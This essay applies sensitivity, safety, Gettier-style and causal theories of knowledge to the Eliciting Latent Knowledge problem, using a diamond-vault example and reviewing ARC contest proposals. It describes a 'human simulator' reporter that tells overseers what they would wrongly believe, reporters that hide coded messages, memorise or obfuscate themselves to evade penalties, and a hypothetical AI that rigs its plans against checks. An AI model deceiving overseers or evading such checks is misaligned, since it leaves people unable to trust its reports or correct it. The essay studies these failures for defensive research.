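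Carter and Nickel doubt that anyone in the chain has to know. In their example, three physicists deny on religious grounds that a particle exists. One of them observes it and submits a paper, and the other two repeat the experiment successfully and recommend publication. None of them believes the result. Stella then teaches it to her physics class. The pupils seem to gain knowledge that nobody before them had, because a sound scientific method does not depend on the beliefs of the people who use it. Tyler Burge replies that the chain has the knowledge collectively. Carter and Nickel suspect that this reply is dogmatic, since an instrument that reports its readings in plain English can give its users knowledge without knowing anything itself.

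An instrument is probably the best model for a reporter. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that making an assertion requires the ability to speak cooperatively, but allows that those without this ability may still transmit knowledge another way. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) is more cautious about language models. It argues that they inherit the products of human testimony without a testifier's standing, and that this inheritance supports what they say only if corrections aimed at the facts survive training. The simulator fails a similar test. Its answer comes from the predictor's state through the footage, but leaves out the one correction the owner needs, that the picture is false.

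Graham's own account goes further than Lackey's, allowing that even wind in the trees could inform a listener if it happened to sound like a sentence and would not have sounded that way unless the sentence were true. As with Henry's barn, whether the simulator's "yes" passes this test in state 1 depends on how common the misleading cases nearby are. The owner may therefore learn from the "yes" that the diamond is safe, but only while hidden tampering is rare.

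## Sensitivity and safety

Graham's test for the wind in the trees is whether the sound would have been different if the sentence had been false. Epistemologists apply a similar test to beliefs and call it sensitivity. A rival condition, safety, concerns how easily the same belief could have been false.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave sensitivity its best-known form in 1981. He held that a person knows p by a given method only if they would not have believed p by that method had p been false. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, point to earlier versions by Fred Dretske in 1971 and Goldman in 1976. Nozick added a second condition to cover the opposite mistake, and a belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. *Where Sensitivity Don’t Work* (2018) describes the pair as requiring that a belief vary with the truth of what is believed and not vary when the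 truth does not.

To work out what would have happened, philosophers use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Following David Lewis, they rank these worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one and look at the closest worlds in which p is false. If the person still believes p there, the belief is not sensitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the example of someone who believes there is a tree in their garden. In the closest world without the tree, nobody planted it and the person does not believe it is there, so the belief is sensitive. The person might still believe in the tree in a world where they are a brain in a vat receiving false sensations, but such worlds are too unlike ours to matter. A belief based on the stopped clock is not sensitive, because the hands would have pointed to 9:12 whatever the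 time.

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, and many prefer safety. Sosa's 1999 version of safety requires that if the person were to believe p, p would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but the two conditions are not equivalent. "If A then B" is normally equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B then not A", but not when the claims are about what would have happened. In Lewis's example, Boris stays away from a party only to avoid Olga, who would have gone whether or not he was there. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. The contrapositive is false, because if Olga had stayed at home, Boris would have gone.

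In its usual form, safety requires that p be true in all nearby worlds in which the person believes it in the same way. Sosa allowed no exceptions. Pritchard requires truth in all the closest worlds but only in most of the other nearby ones, because he thinks luck comes in degrees. Someone a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone missed by a metre. The clock-reader's belief is unsafe on either version, since a glance one minute later would have produced a false belief.

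### The conditions written for a reporter

Let s be the predictor's state, Z(s) the fact as s represents it, and R(s) the reporter's answer. For the question about the diamond, Z(s) is "yes" if the predictor represents the diamond as present and "no" if it represents the diamond as gone. The two conditions then become:

- **Sensitivity:** R(s) = Z(s), and R(s′) ≠ R(s) in the nearest state s′ for which Z(s′) ≠ Z(s).
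- **Safety:** R(s) = Z(s), and R(s′) = Z(s′) in every near state s′ for which R(s′) = R(s).

On Pritchard's version of safety, the second clause must hold in every very near state and in most of the other near ones.

Both definitions use Z(s), so they measure whether an answer follows the predictor's representation, which is what ELK is about. This also avoids a standard objection to sensitivity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a case from Jonathan Vogel. We know that the 72 golfers in a tournament will not all get a hole-in-one on the same difficult hole, but we would still believe this if they were all about to do it. *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* notes that beliefs based on induction are typically insensitive in this way. Similarly, a predictor might represent a diamond in a sealed box as safe because such boxes have always held, and it would have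 done so even if this box had failed. The translator's "yes" would then be insensitive to the diamond itself but sensitive to the representation, because the translator would have answered "no" if the predictor had represented the diamond as gone.

Applying either condition requires deciding which states are near. One could count the features that differ between two states, measure the distance between the predictor's internal values, or consider which other plans the search might easily have chosen, and these methods can give different results.

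Philosophers also judge nearness differently for the two conditions. For sensitivity, they ask what would have happened if p had been false, and they normally hold the past fixed. For safety, a nearby world can have a different past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper who sees red shoes under red lights. She does not know that they are red if white shoes could easily have been on display, even though somebody would have had to put them there before she arrived. In the vault, safety should therefore cover other plans that the search could easily have chosen, while sensitivity may keep the actual plan and change only what happens to the diamond.

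### Both tests on the four states

The simplest measure of distance between two of the vault's four states is the number of features, out of the camera and the diamond, that differ between them.

| State | Simulator's answer | Sensitive? | Safe if one change is near? | Safe if two changes are near? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: camera intact, diamond present | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2: camera intact, diamond gone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
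| 3: tampered with, diamond gone | Yes (wrong) | No | No | No |
| 4: tampered with, diamond present | Yes | No | No | No |

In state 1, the nearest state without the diamond is state 2, an ordinary theft in front of a working camera. The simulator would have answered "no" there, so its "yes" in state 1 is sensitive. In state 4, the nearest state without the diamond is state 3, in which the inner door gives way. The false picture stays on the screen and the simulator still answers "yes", so its "yes" in state 4 is not sensitive. The direct translator passes the sensitivity and safety tests in every state, because its answer always equals Z(s).

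Whether the simulator's answer in state 1 is sensitive depends on which thief might have come. Suppose the only possible thief is the careful robber described earlier, who steals only when the theft will go unnoticed. If the diamond were gone, the camera would be showing a false picture and the simulator would still answer "yes". Its answer in state 1 is therefore insensitive, although no robber has come near the vault and nothing in the room is different. Saul Kripke found the same weakness in the case of Henry and the barns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether Henry's belief is sensitive depends on whether anyone could have built a façade on that spot. If the ground there is unsuitable, his belief is sensitive, although his situation seems no better.

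Whether the simulator's "yes" in state 4 is safe depends on the door. If the door only just held, state 3 is near and the "yes" is unsafe. If the door is practically unbreakable, the diamond is present in every near state, so the "yes" is safe even though it comes from a false picture. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta found a similar gap in safety as a condition on knowledge. In their example, Smith has good evidence for the false belief that Jones owns a Ford. He deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. He knows nothing about Brown, who has no musical talent and could not easily win one. Smith's conclusion is true in every nearby world, but he is still right by luck. Sensitivity does better with the unbreakable door, because the simulator's "yes" fails that test. It would have given the same answer if the diamond were gone and the camera still rigged.

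In training, the weak AI's tampering is always obvious. If nobody else in the training cases could tamper invisibly either, states 3 and 4 are remote on any reasonable measure, and a safe diamond and a visible theft are each other's closest alternatives. Every answer the simulator gives in training is then both sensitive and safe, even though it will miss all hidden tampering later. This is possible because sensitivity and safety are conditions on individual answers, not on the reporter that gives them.

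### Which objections matter for reporters

The most influential objection to sensitivity concerns closure, the principle that people who know something also know whatever they can see follows from it. If someone with hands had just lost them, they would no longer believe they had hands, so that belief is sensitive. Their belief that they are not a handless brain in a vat is insensitive, because a brain in a vat would believe it too. On Nozick's account, they therefore know that they have hands but not that they are not a handless brain in a vat, although the second follows from the first. Nozick accepted this result. Wolff (1998) mentions an even odder result, also noted by Nozick in *Philosophical Explanations*, that someone can know "p and q" without knowing q.

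A version of this problem arises in the vault. In state 1, the simulator's answer that the diamond is present can be sensitive. If the diamond is present, it has not disappeared behind a false picture, and the simulator answers "yes" when asked whether this is so. But this second answer is insensitive, because the simulator would also give it in state 3, the only state in which it is false. The combination is awkward for a theory of knowledge, but it is a useful warning to the owner that a reporter can pass a test on one question and fail it on a consequence that matters more. Trainers who use sensitivity should apply it directly to questions about tampering.

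Safety can also violate closure. Suppose that a county's fake barns are all red and that some of its real barns are blue. Peter Murphy points out that if safety allows no nearby errors, a driver who sees a blue barn has a safe belief that it is a blue barn but an unsafe belief that it is a barn. Allowing a few errors would mean that people can know in advance that their lottery tickets will lose, which many philosophers deny. An owner has a practical reason to agree with them, because a search through billions of plans may find one that hides a theft even if only one in a million does.

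Sensitivity can't be tested for necessary truths, because there is no possible world in which, for example, 7 is not a prime number. Any belief in a necessary truth also passes a simple version of safety, even if the belief comes from a guess. The same problems arise in the vault when a fact never varies across the test cases. If the diamond is present in all of them, a reporter that always answers "yes" counts as safe, and its sensitivity can't be tested.

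Pritchard's remedy is to check what else the same method would lead the person to believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains one of the philosopher Timothy Williamson's versions of safety with the case of Pat, who believes whatever is written on cards drawn from a hat. From the first card, Pat comes to believe that oranges are fruits, and from the next, that America is a province of Australia. Pat's belief about oranges is unsafe because the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else.

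This wider version of safety suits a reporter better because a reporter has to answer many questions. If states one change away count as near, the simulator's "yes" about the diamond in state 1 is safe on the narrower version. But in state 4, which is also one change away, the simulator wrongly answers that the camera shows the real room, so the "yes" about the diamond is unsafe on the wider version.

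Both conditions also mention a method, and philosophers disagree about how finely to divide methods. Looking at things is a method, and so is the narrower one of looking at large objects close up in good light. Williamson divides methods very finely. He treats seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different bases for a belief. He also separates judging someone's marital status by a ring they always wear from judging it by one they often leave at home. Nozick held that people must be able to tell their own methods apart, which rules out such fine divisions. Williamson and Pritchard reject that requirement.

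Dividing methods this finely would be a serious mistake for a reporter. Reading footage from an intact camera would count as one method and reading footage from a rigged camera as another. State 3 would then be irrelevant to the "yes" in state 1, and that answer would count as safe however common tampering became. The owner cannot tell which of these methods produced a given answer. It makes more sense to treat the whole function R as the method, including any hidden branches that translate some states and simulate a human on others. The method is easier to specify here than in the human case, because a trained reporter is a definite program with definite inputs.

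The hardest objection to dismiss is that "near" is vague. In a counterexample from Juan Comesaña, Judy gives everyone the same accurate directions to a Halloween party, but the host will move the party if Judy sees a man called Michael. A guest who almost came in a very realistic Michael costume gets correct directions and seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have been misled. A defender of safety can reply that the world with the costume is not near in the relevant sense, but must then explain what that sense is. Williamson concedes that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether their belief is safe. That may be acceptable in philosophy, but it gives a developer nothing to compute. Dacela (2019) argues in *Are Modal Conditions Necessary for Knowledge?* that no new ranking of worlds can deal with the problem cases for sensitivity or safety.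 For reporters, another option is to stop ranking states and choose the comparison by the human verdict.

### Holding the verdict fixed

Let V(s) be the human verdict in state s. A reporter passes the same-verdict test if, for every pair of states s and s′,

V(s) = V(s′) and Z(s) ≠ Z(s′) together imply R(s) ≠ R(s′).

The reporter must give different answers in two situations that look the same to people if the predictor represents the facts differently in each. The Alignment Research Center used such a pair, matching states 1 and 3, to explain one group of contest entries.

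Any reporter whose answer is a function g of the verdict fails on every such pair:

If V(s) = V(s′), then R(s) = g(V(s)) = g(V(s′)) = R(s′).

The human simulator is the simplest example, where g leaves the verdict unchanged. The reporter that invents a new dictionary for each state also fails wherever it matches the verdict, even though it reads every number in the state. The translator always passes, because R(s) = Z(s).

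In the four-state vault, the test and the training labels together allow only one set of answers. The verdict is "yes" in states 1, 3 and 4, and the labels fix the answer in state 1 as "yes". To pass on states 1 and 3, the reporter must answer "no" in state 3. To pass on states 3 and 4, it must then answer "yes" in state 4. The labels also fix the answer in state 2 as "no", so the reporter must agree with the translator in all four states. The labels are needed because a reporter that always gave the opposite of the translator's answer would also pass the test.

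The test would be far too strict as a condition on human knowledge. A brain in a vat can have the same sensations as a person with hands and reach the same verdict, so nobody would know that they had hands. Much of the appeal of sensitivity and safety is that they let philosophers ignore remote sceptical cases like this one. But the test is reasonable for a reporter, because a reporter can meet it. People have only their evidence to go on, while the reporter's input is the predictor's state, which by assumption contains the difference between the two cases.

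The test holds the verdict fixed and lets the plan vary. If the early footage and the plan were both fixed, a predictor that always computes the same state from them would leave nothing to compare. The useful pairs of cases have plans that differ in a way that means nothing to a human.

### Why the test needs missing labels

If two states get the same verdict but the facts are opposite, the verdict is wrong in exactly one of them, assuming that the predictor is right. To train a reporter on such a pair, someone must therefore know the answer in a case that people misjudge, and the developers don't have labels for those cases.

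Developers cannot avoid this by requiring different answers whenever the verdicts match. With the frequencies assumed earlier, 95 cases in 100 have the verdict "yes", and the diamond is present in 91 of them. If two of these 95 cases are picked at random, the chance that the diamond is present in only one is about 2 × (91/95) × (4/95), or 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of pairs, the honest answers are the same.

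Extra evidence could reveal some of the useful pairs. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers cameras, microphones or seismographs whose readings the human labellers see but the predictor does not have to predict. With those readings, footage that fooled the labellers before might no longer do so. The likely replacement for the simulator is a reporter that predicts all the readings, including those from the extra sensors, and simulates a person who has seen them. This need not take much more computation, and the AI may work out where the sensors are, for instance from the developers' past actions. The new reporter succeeds on the pairs that the extra sensors reveal but fails on pairs that deceive people even with those sensors.

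Another suggestion is to train a model to predict what a sensor *would* show from a description of the sensor. A human could then look at the predicted readings of many imaginary sensors. But all the training data come from real sensors. If the model knows that no sensor fits the description, it may infer that someone has entered a strange description, and predict whatever usually follows from that. Even a correct prediction may be a false picture of the vault, because if the vault's AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, it would have tampered with this one too.

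Developers could also search for a short series of actions that exposes the deception afterwards. If a few steps are enough to reveal something suspicious, the vault has probably been tampered with. In ARC's example, tampering that takes an AI 10N + 100 steps can be undone in N steps. A 200-step attempt takes 10 steps to undo, so it looks suspicious. By the same formula, a 1,600-step attempt takes 150 steps to undo, but creating a new deception from scratch could take little more than 100, so on this measure the most thorough tampering looks more innocent than an untouched vault.

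### Rewarding answers that vary

Several entrants in ARC's contest tried to separate the two reporters without labels for the hard cases. They noticed that the translator's answers vary more, because it distinguishes situations that the simulator treats alike. The developers could reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or for answers that change when the predictor's state changes. This resembles Nozick's requirement that belief vary with the truth, but any variation would increase the reward, whether or not it tracks the truth.

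The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that starts a sequence of random-looking choices. It estimates the probability a human would give each possible answer, then uses the seed to pick an answer with that probability. In training, people are sure of the answers, so it nearly always picks the right one. Outside training, its answers vary with the predictor's state, but in a way unrelated to the diamond.

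Suppose the human knows the invented frequencies. When the screen shows a diamond, the seeded reporter answers "no" in 4 cases out of 95, as often as the translator does. Both sets of answers have the same entropy, about 0.25 bits per answer, so a reward for unpredictability would be the same for both. But while the translator answers "no" only in state 3, the seeded reporter can do so in any state, so it catches only about 4 percent of the hidden thefts and raises false alarms at the same rate. If the seeded reporter answered at random half the time, it would earn a higher reward than the translator.

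Other entrants proposed paying only for useful variation. A second AI would receive the reporter's answers and use them to guess the predictor's internal values, to predict future observations, or to defend the sensors. Random-looking answers would be little help, especially if the second AI had limited computing power and could not work out how the reporter had used the seed. (Usefulness to a person would be a poor substitute. The simulator has already seen the predicted video, so its answers describe a world in which a human's own predictions come true.)

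This proposal fails if the reporter can send coded messages. It could vary its wording without changing the meaning, or follow an arbitrary code when it answers questions that people are unsure about. The entrants replied by restricting the possible answers and checking that answers to different questions are consistent. The reporter would then have to encode its message in its choice among complete, consistent stories. It might use facts unrelated to anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The developers can leave out questions like that, but when tampering is possible, the footage always leaves many other facts open, including whether tampering occurred. The reporter might encode part of its message in its answer to that question.

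The Alignment Research Center thought this last counterexample needed a substantial extra assumption, that such a code can be efficient, and gave these proposals prizes. The plain variability proposals received only honourable mentions. Under the same-verdict test, a coded reporter's answers depend on s, and another AI can recover information about s from them, but the answers need not depend on Z(s), the part of s that the owner asked about.

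### Requiring answers that change gradually

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that starts from the opposite symptom, which is that the simulator sometimes changes its answer when almost nothing has changed in the world. Suppose that a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and then takes the real one. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each later attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of video. A human can see the trick in the first nine attempts but not in the tenth. The simulator therefore answers "no" nine times and then "yes", whereas the translator answers "no" every time.

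This corresponds to Nozick's other requirement, that belief should stay the same when the truth does. It might supply the missing label. People can correctly label the ninth attempt "no", and a penalty on sudden changes would push the reporter to give the same answer for the tenth, which people would have misjudged. The developers would look for pairs of cases in which the predictor's internal values are close and penalise the reporter if its answers are far apart. They could concentrate on quantities that people expect to change smoothly, such as the positions of objects.

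The argument then depends on whether states that are close in the predictor are also close in the world. The predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change but can make the difference between a diamond being present and absent. An honest translation would have to change abruptly there, while a simulator might change more smoothly.

The four-state vault can show how the penalty might fall on the wrong reporter. If a predictor's state has one value for the diamond, one for the camera and 1,000 for the predicted footage, 200 of which show the diamond, then states 1 and 3 differ in only two values, those for the diamond and the camera. States 2 and 3 differ in 201, the camera value and the 200 for the picture, although the diamond is gone in both. By this count, state 3 is much closer to state 1, where people correctly say "yes", than to state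 2, where they correctly say "no". A penalty on different answers in close states would therefore push the reporter towards "yes" in state 3. The simulator already gives that answer, so the penalty would fall on the translator for correctly answering "no".

The developers could try to train the predictor to use a smoother representation, for example one in which small changes to the state cause only small changes in the footage or in what happens next. It is unclear whether such a representation always exists. The world is not always smooth, since a slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had found no definition of continuity that reliably favours the translator, though it left open that one might exist.

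Developers could compare plans instead of internal states. A robber who has to specify what the rigged camera shows could have specified something impossible, which anyone would recognise as false. If a small edit to a plan produces tampering that people can recognise, they have reason to distrust the original. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing action 34,279 would then shut the AI down instead of producing visible tampering. A less contrived plan could be just as fragile if early steps have to prepare for chaotic events later.

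In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told contest entrants to allow for hidden tampering that doesn't resemble any visible tampering a human could understand. This is a worst-case assumption, and ARC accepts that in practice the two may often be similar enough for people to notice.

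## Causes and false premises

Sensitivity and safety both depend on cases that did not happen, so they need a measure of how near those cases are to the actual one. Two older replies to Gettier depend only on how a belief came about in the actual case. Michael Clark published the first in December 1963, six months after Gettier's paper. He required every ground for the belief to be true, along with the grounds for those grounds, and so on. Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, instead required a suitable causal connection between the fact and the belief.

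Gettier's second case shows how the two differ. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has owned one for years and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car is rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Clark would say that Smith lacks knowledge because his premise about Jones is false. Goldman would say that Smith lacks knowledge because Brown's being in Barcelona, which makes the conclusion true, did not help cause Smith's belief.

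### The four states again

A person who watches the vault's video and concludes that the diamond is safe relies on a premise such as "the camera shows the room". The causal chain that matters for ELK runs from what the predictor represents to the reporter's answer.

| State | "The camera shows the room" | How the simulator reaches its answer | Clark's condition | Causal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
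| 1 | True | Represented diamond → predicted video of it → "yes" | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | True | Represented empty pedestal → predicted video of it → "no" | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | False | Represented false picture → predicted video of a diamond → "yes" (wrong) | Fails | Fails |
| 4 | False | Represented false picture → predicted video of a diamond → "yes" | Fails | Fails |

The lucky answer in state 4 fails both conditions no matter how firmly the inner door held, although that detail mattered for safety. Every answer the simulator gives in training satisfies both conditions.

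One of Goldman's examples is very close to state 4. A man faces a vase, but a laser photograph of a different vase blocks his view and looks exactly like a real one. He correctly believes that there is a vase in front of him, but he does not see it, because the real vase plays no part in causing his belief.

State 4 is less simple if the robber copied his false picture from the room, because the diamond's earlier presence then helped to cause the picture. Since nobody moved the diamond, its earlier presence also helps to explain why it is there now. Goldman accepts a common cause of this kind as a suitable connection. But he also requires someone who infers a fact to correctly reconstruct the important links in the causal chain, and this excludes state 4 because the viewer wrongly thinks that the camera is filming the diamond. In Goldman's own example, a misprint reverses the meaning of a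 newspaper story by adding the word "not". A reader who overlooks the "not" forms a true belief, and an unbroken causal chain connects the fact to his belief, but he doesn't know the fact because he is wrong about what the paper printed.

Goldman allowed a belief and the fact it is about to be connected by a common cause, so that people could know about the future. If a man tells a friend on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, his going cannot cause the friend's belief on Sunday, but his intention causes both. If he changes his mind and kidnappers then force him to go downtown, the friend's belief is still true but is not knowledge.

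Predictors need the same allowance because they forecast events. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski imagines a predictor that sees someone push the first domino in a row and knows that the last one will fall. If somebody stepped in to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so a test that intervenes on the outcome would wrongly imply that the predictor doesn't know. Goldman's theory avoids this mistake because the push causes both the fall and the expectation.

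### Whose premise is it?

The simulator fails Clark's condition in state 4 only if "the camera shows the room" is one of its own grounds. Arguably that premise belongs to the human whose reasoning the simulator reproduces. A lawyer can predict a gullible jury's verdict by following its mistaken reasoning step by step without accepting any of it, and her prediction then doesn't rest on a falsehood. On this reading, the simulator's only ground is that a person would say yes, which is true in state 4, so the simulator meets the condition.

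But the lawyer's forecast is about the jury. If someone asks her whether the defendant is guilty and she repeats the verdict she expects, her answer is only as reliable as the jury's premises. The reporter is in the same position, because the owner asked about the diamond. The premise may also have an identifiable causal role inside the program. In a simulator that reproduces human reasoning in stages, changing the value for "the camera shows the room" to "no" would change the answer, which seems enough to make the premise one of the reporter's grounds.

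However, training could produce a simulator that has no such value and goes straight from the predicted pixels to "yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against conditions like Clark's with a case much like Roddy's sheep. James mistakes a perfect robot dog for a real one while a real dog is hidden nearby. He has arguably inferred nothing, so his belief doesn't rest on a false premise. Two simulators that give identical answers could therefore differ in whether they meet Clark's condition, depending on how gradient descent arranged the computation.

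The owner may also rely on a false premise. An owner who thinks the reporter reads the diamond's location from the predictor's state is wrong in state 1 as well as in state 4. On a strict reading of Clark, that owner does not know in state 1 that the diamond is there, even though the camera is working and the answer is true. Goldman's theory gives a less definite result, because it requires the owner to be right about the important causal links, and Goldman admits that he has no general way to say which links are important. People can read a clock without knowing how its gears work, but whether the reporter reads the predictor's state or imitates a viewer seems more important than such details.

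The strict reading, which rules out any false ground, is too strict. In an example from Keith Lehrer, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he believes that Jones and Brown, who both work there, each own one. He is wrong about Brown, but he still knows that someone in the office owns a Ford. A predictor with trillions of values will probably have some of them wrong in every state, so the strict reading could disqualify the direct translator too.

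Goldman's remedy requires only enough true grounds to secure one causal connection between the fact and the belief. If the vault had two cameras and a robber rigged one, a viewer who trusted both would have a false premise but could still learn from the intact camera that the diamond was there.

Clark's condition can also be too weak. John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat describe a case in which Jones sells his Ford and wins another in a raffle an hour later. Smith heard yesterday that Jones had always owned a Ford. He correctly believes that Jones owns one now, and the grounds he would cite are all true. Goldman replies on Clark's behalf that Smith also falsely assumes that Jones's owning a Ford yesterday would lead to his owning one today. But if such causal assumptions count as grounds, Clark's condition is nearly the same as Goldman's.

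### Through the diamond or through the video

A causal connection is still not enough to distinguish the two reporters. In a simplified predictor with three values, z records whether the diamond is present, c records whether the camera is intact, and v records what the predicted video shows. The predictor computes v from z and c. The direct translator answers with z, and the human simulator answers with v. In state 1, z is a cause of both answers, but it affects the simulator's answer only through v.

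Changing the values separately reveals the difference. Each row of this table starts from state 1, where both reporters answer "yes".

| Change to the predictor's state | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond gone, video recomputed | No | No |
| Diamond gone, video left as it was | No | Yes |
| Diamond present, video changed to an empty pedestal | Yes | No |

Recomputing the video produces state 2, an ordinary theft, and training includes many examples of those. Leaving the video unchanged applies the same-verdict test to an edited state instead of a separate case.

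An answer is anchored only if z determines it when z and v disagree. It is not enough for z to be one of the answer's causes. Goldman points out that if someone pushes a fifth leg under a table that already stands on four, the new leg becomes one of the causes of the table's not falling. Similarly, if a reporter answered "yes" whenever either z or v indicated a diamond, z would be a cause of its answer in state 1. But in state 3 the reporter would still answer "yes" because of the video alone.

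The Alignment Research Center's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a similar aim for the predictor itself. ARC wants to tell whether a model predicts a smiling face on camera because it predicts a smiling person in the room or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera.

Nobody knows which value in a trained predictor stands for the diamond, though this is obvious in the three-value model. ARC and the entrants in its contest therefore looked for ways to favour the right route without identifying z.

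### Penalising variables the predictor computes late

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes, and the values that represent the diamond should come earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered letting a reporter choose which of the predictor's values to read, and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is like attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring heads that branch off early. The penalty must also include the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

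The penalty often falls on the simulator, as intended. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip where a viewer can see it.

The counterexample is the careful robber from state 4, who rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, it is settled that a human will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that the human will think so. In this case, it answers "yes" before the translator has enough information to answer.

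Training favours this reporter if the shortcut ever saves work on a labelled case, which can happen even in state 1. Suppose the predictor has computed by step 10 that any thief who comes tonight will leave no trace on camera, but doesn't compute until step 40 that no thief is coming. Both reporters correctly answer "yes", but the bad one reads 30 fewer steps. If this happens in 10 training cases out of 1,000, and both reporters need 40 steps in the rest, the bad reporter averages 39.7 steps and the translator 40. With no errors in the labels to separate them, even that small difference favours the bad reporter.

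The shortcut uses the predictor's information about what a viewer will believe, not the predicted video, so denying the reporter access to the video does not force it to base its answers on the diamond.

The penalty also assumes that the predictor computes causes before effects. Demski notes, in criticising another proposal, that reasoning often goes from effects to causes, as when someone infers a past event from a new observation. Some inference methods start with a guess about every variable and revise the guesses repeatedly. A predictor that worked like this might have no stage at which it had computed what happens to the diamond but not what the video shows.

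Contest entrants proposed several variations, which the Alignment Research Center grouped by how the reporter gets its values. If the reporter chooses them case by case, the careful robber defeats the proposal again, because a few values may be enough to determine what a viewer will believe. If the developers fix a small set of values for each question, those values may not contain the information an honest reporter needs. For example, a predictor might keep a list of claims in an internal language and store each new claim wherever there is room at the time.

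The remaining option is to give each reporter a random subset of the values and hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. This works badly if simulation needs far fewer values than translation. If translation needs 1,000 particular values and simulation needs 5 others, then even at the best deletion rate, fewer than one subset in 500 keeps all 1,000 and loses at least one of the 5. Someone who trained several thousand reporters would still expect a few honest ones, but the odds worsen in proportion to the number of values translation needs.

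Other proposals would compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, so that the result could be used to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. A compressor can defeat this by simulating the human and passing on a code for the human's conclusions, so the reporter's answers still come from the video even though the reporter never sees it. ARC gave these proposals prizes. It was unsure whether a compressor could do this with a realistic amount of computation, since the most obvious method involves listing every possible world.

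### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether that predictor's 38th and 187th values are equal. Its answers would be meaningless for a predictor that used those values for something else. The simulator needs to find only the plan and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

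Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested penalizing a reporter both for its complexity and for working well with many predictors, where "working well" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions. The added penalty is the logarithm of the number of such predictors. Suppose, for example, that the translator works well with 2²⁰⁰ possible predictors and the simulator with 2⁹⁰⁰. In base 2, the added penalties are 200 and 900 bits, so the simulator has the lower total penalty only if its program is more than 700 bits shorter than the translator's.

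A simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising its predictor. Before answering, it checks whether the predictor matches the memorised one, and it outputs nonsense if not. It then works with exactly one predictor, and because the logarithm of one is zero, the penalty is zero. Its answers now depend on every detail of the predictor, but only through this check. The content of its answers about the diamond still comes from the simulated viewer.

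This trick requires space to store a description of the predictor. If the description takes a million bits, the memorising simulator wins only if the translator is about a million bits longer than a plain simulator. If it takes 100 bits, the memorising simulator wins even when a plain simulator is up to 100 bits longer than the translator. A very large predictor can have a short description, as the one in the Game of Life does. Christiano and colleagues think the typical predictor is much more complex than its reporter, and see significant promise in the idea for that case.

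Two contest entries tried to catch the memorising simulator by also penalising any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. Removing the password check would be such a conversion. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could be a scrambled program, rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can adapt its parts for another purpose. Many researchers think such scrambling is possible. Converting a scrambled simulator would then be as hard as building a new one, and if simulation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a translator.

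### Editing the predictor's state

Demski won a prize for a proposal that tests more directly how the reporter reaches an answer. A person asks the reporter questions about a case, then picks a different answer to one of them, such as that a thief was standing by the pedestal at two o'clock. The developers look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer. They rerun everything the predictor computes from the changed values, ask the reporter other questions, and have the person judge whether its new answers are plausible.

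With a direct translator, the change puts a thief in the represented room. When the later computation runs again, the thief has effects such as an alarm, a man in the next few minutes of video and perhaps a missing diamond. A simple simulator reports a thief only if the video suggests one, so the smallest change may be to add a man to the two o'clock frame. Nothing else in the Bayes-net predictor depends on that frame. The frames before and after it still show an empty room, so the person will find this story very strange.

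The person can also ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the video and the plan are the same. A simple simulator always gives the same answer to the same video and plan, so no such change will alter its answer. If the change succeeds, the person knows what an honest reporter should say about the diamond, because the person chose the answer. The proposal thus tries to create the missing labels for hidden tampering.

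As with the consistency tests, a person's sense of what is plausible is an imperfect guide, because the predictor may understand causes that people do not. Demski thinks judging a reporter's story by its plausibility should still give some useful information, though he does not treat the human model as a gold standard. For a related proposal, he suggests averaging the penalty over the causal models that people consider possible.

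ARC first objects that the change may be hard to define. Defining it is easiest if each answer depends on a fixed set of values, but a predictor that stores its claims in unpredictable places has no fixed set of values for the diamond. A developer could still look for the change that alters the fewest values, which leads to the main counterexample.

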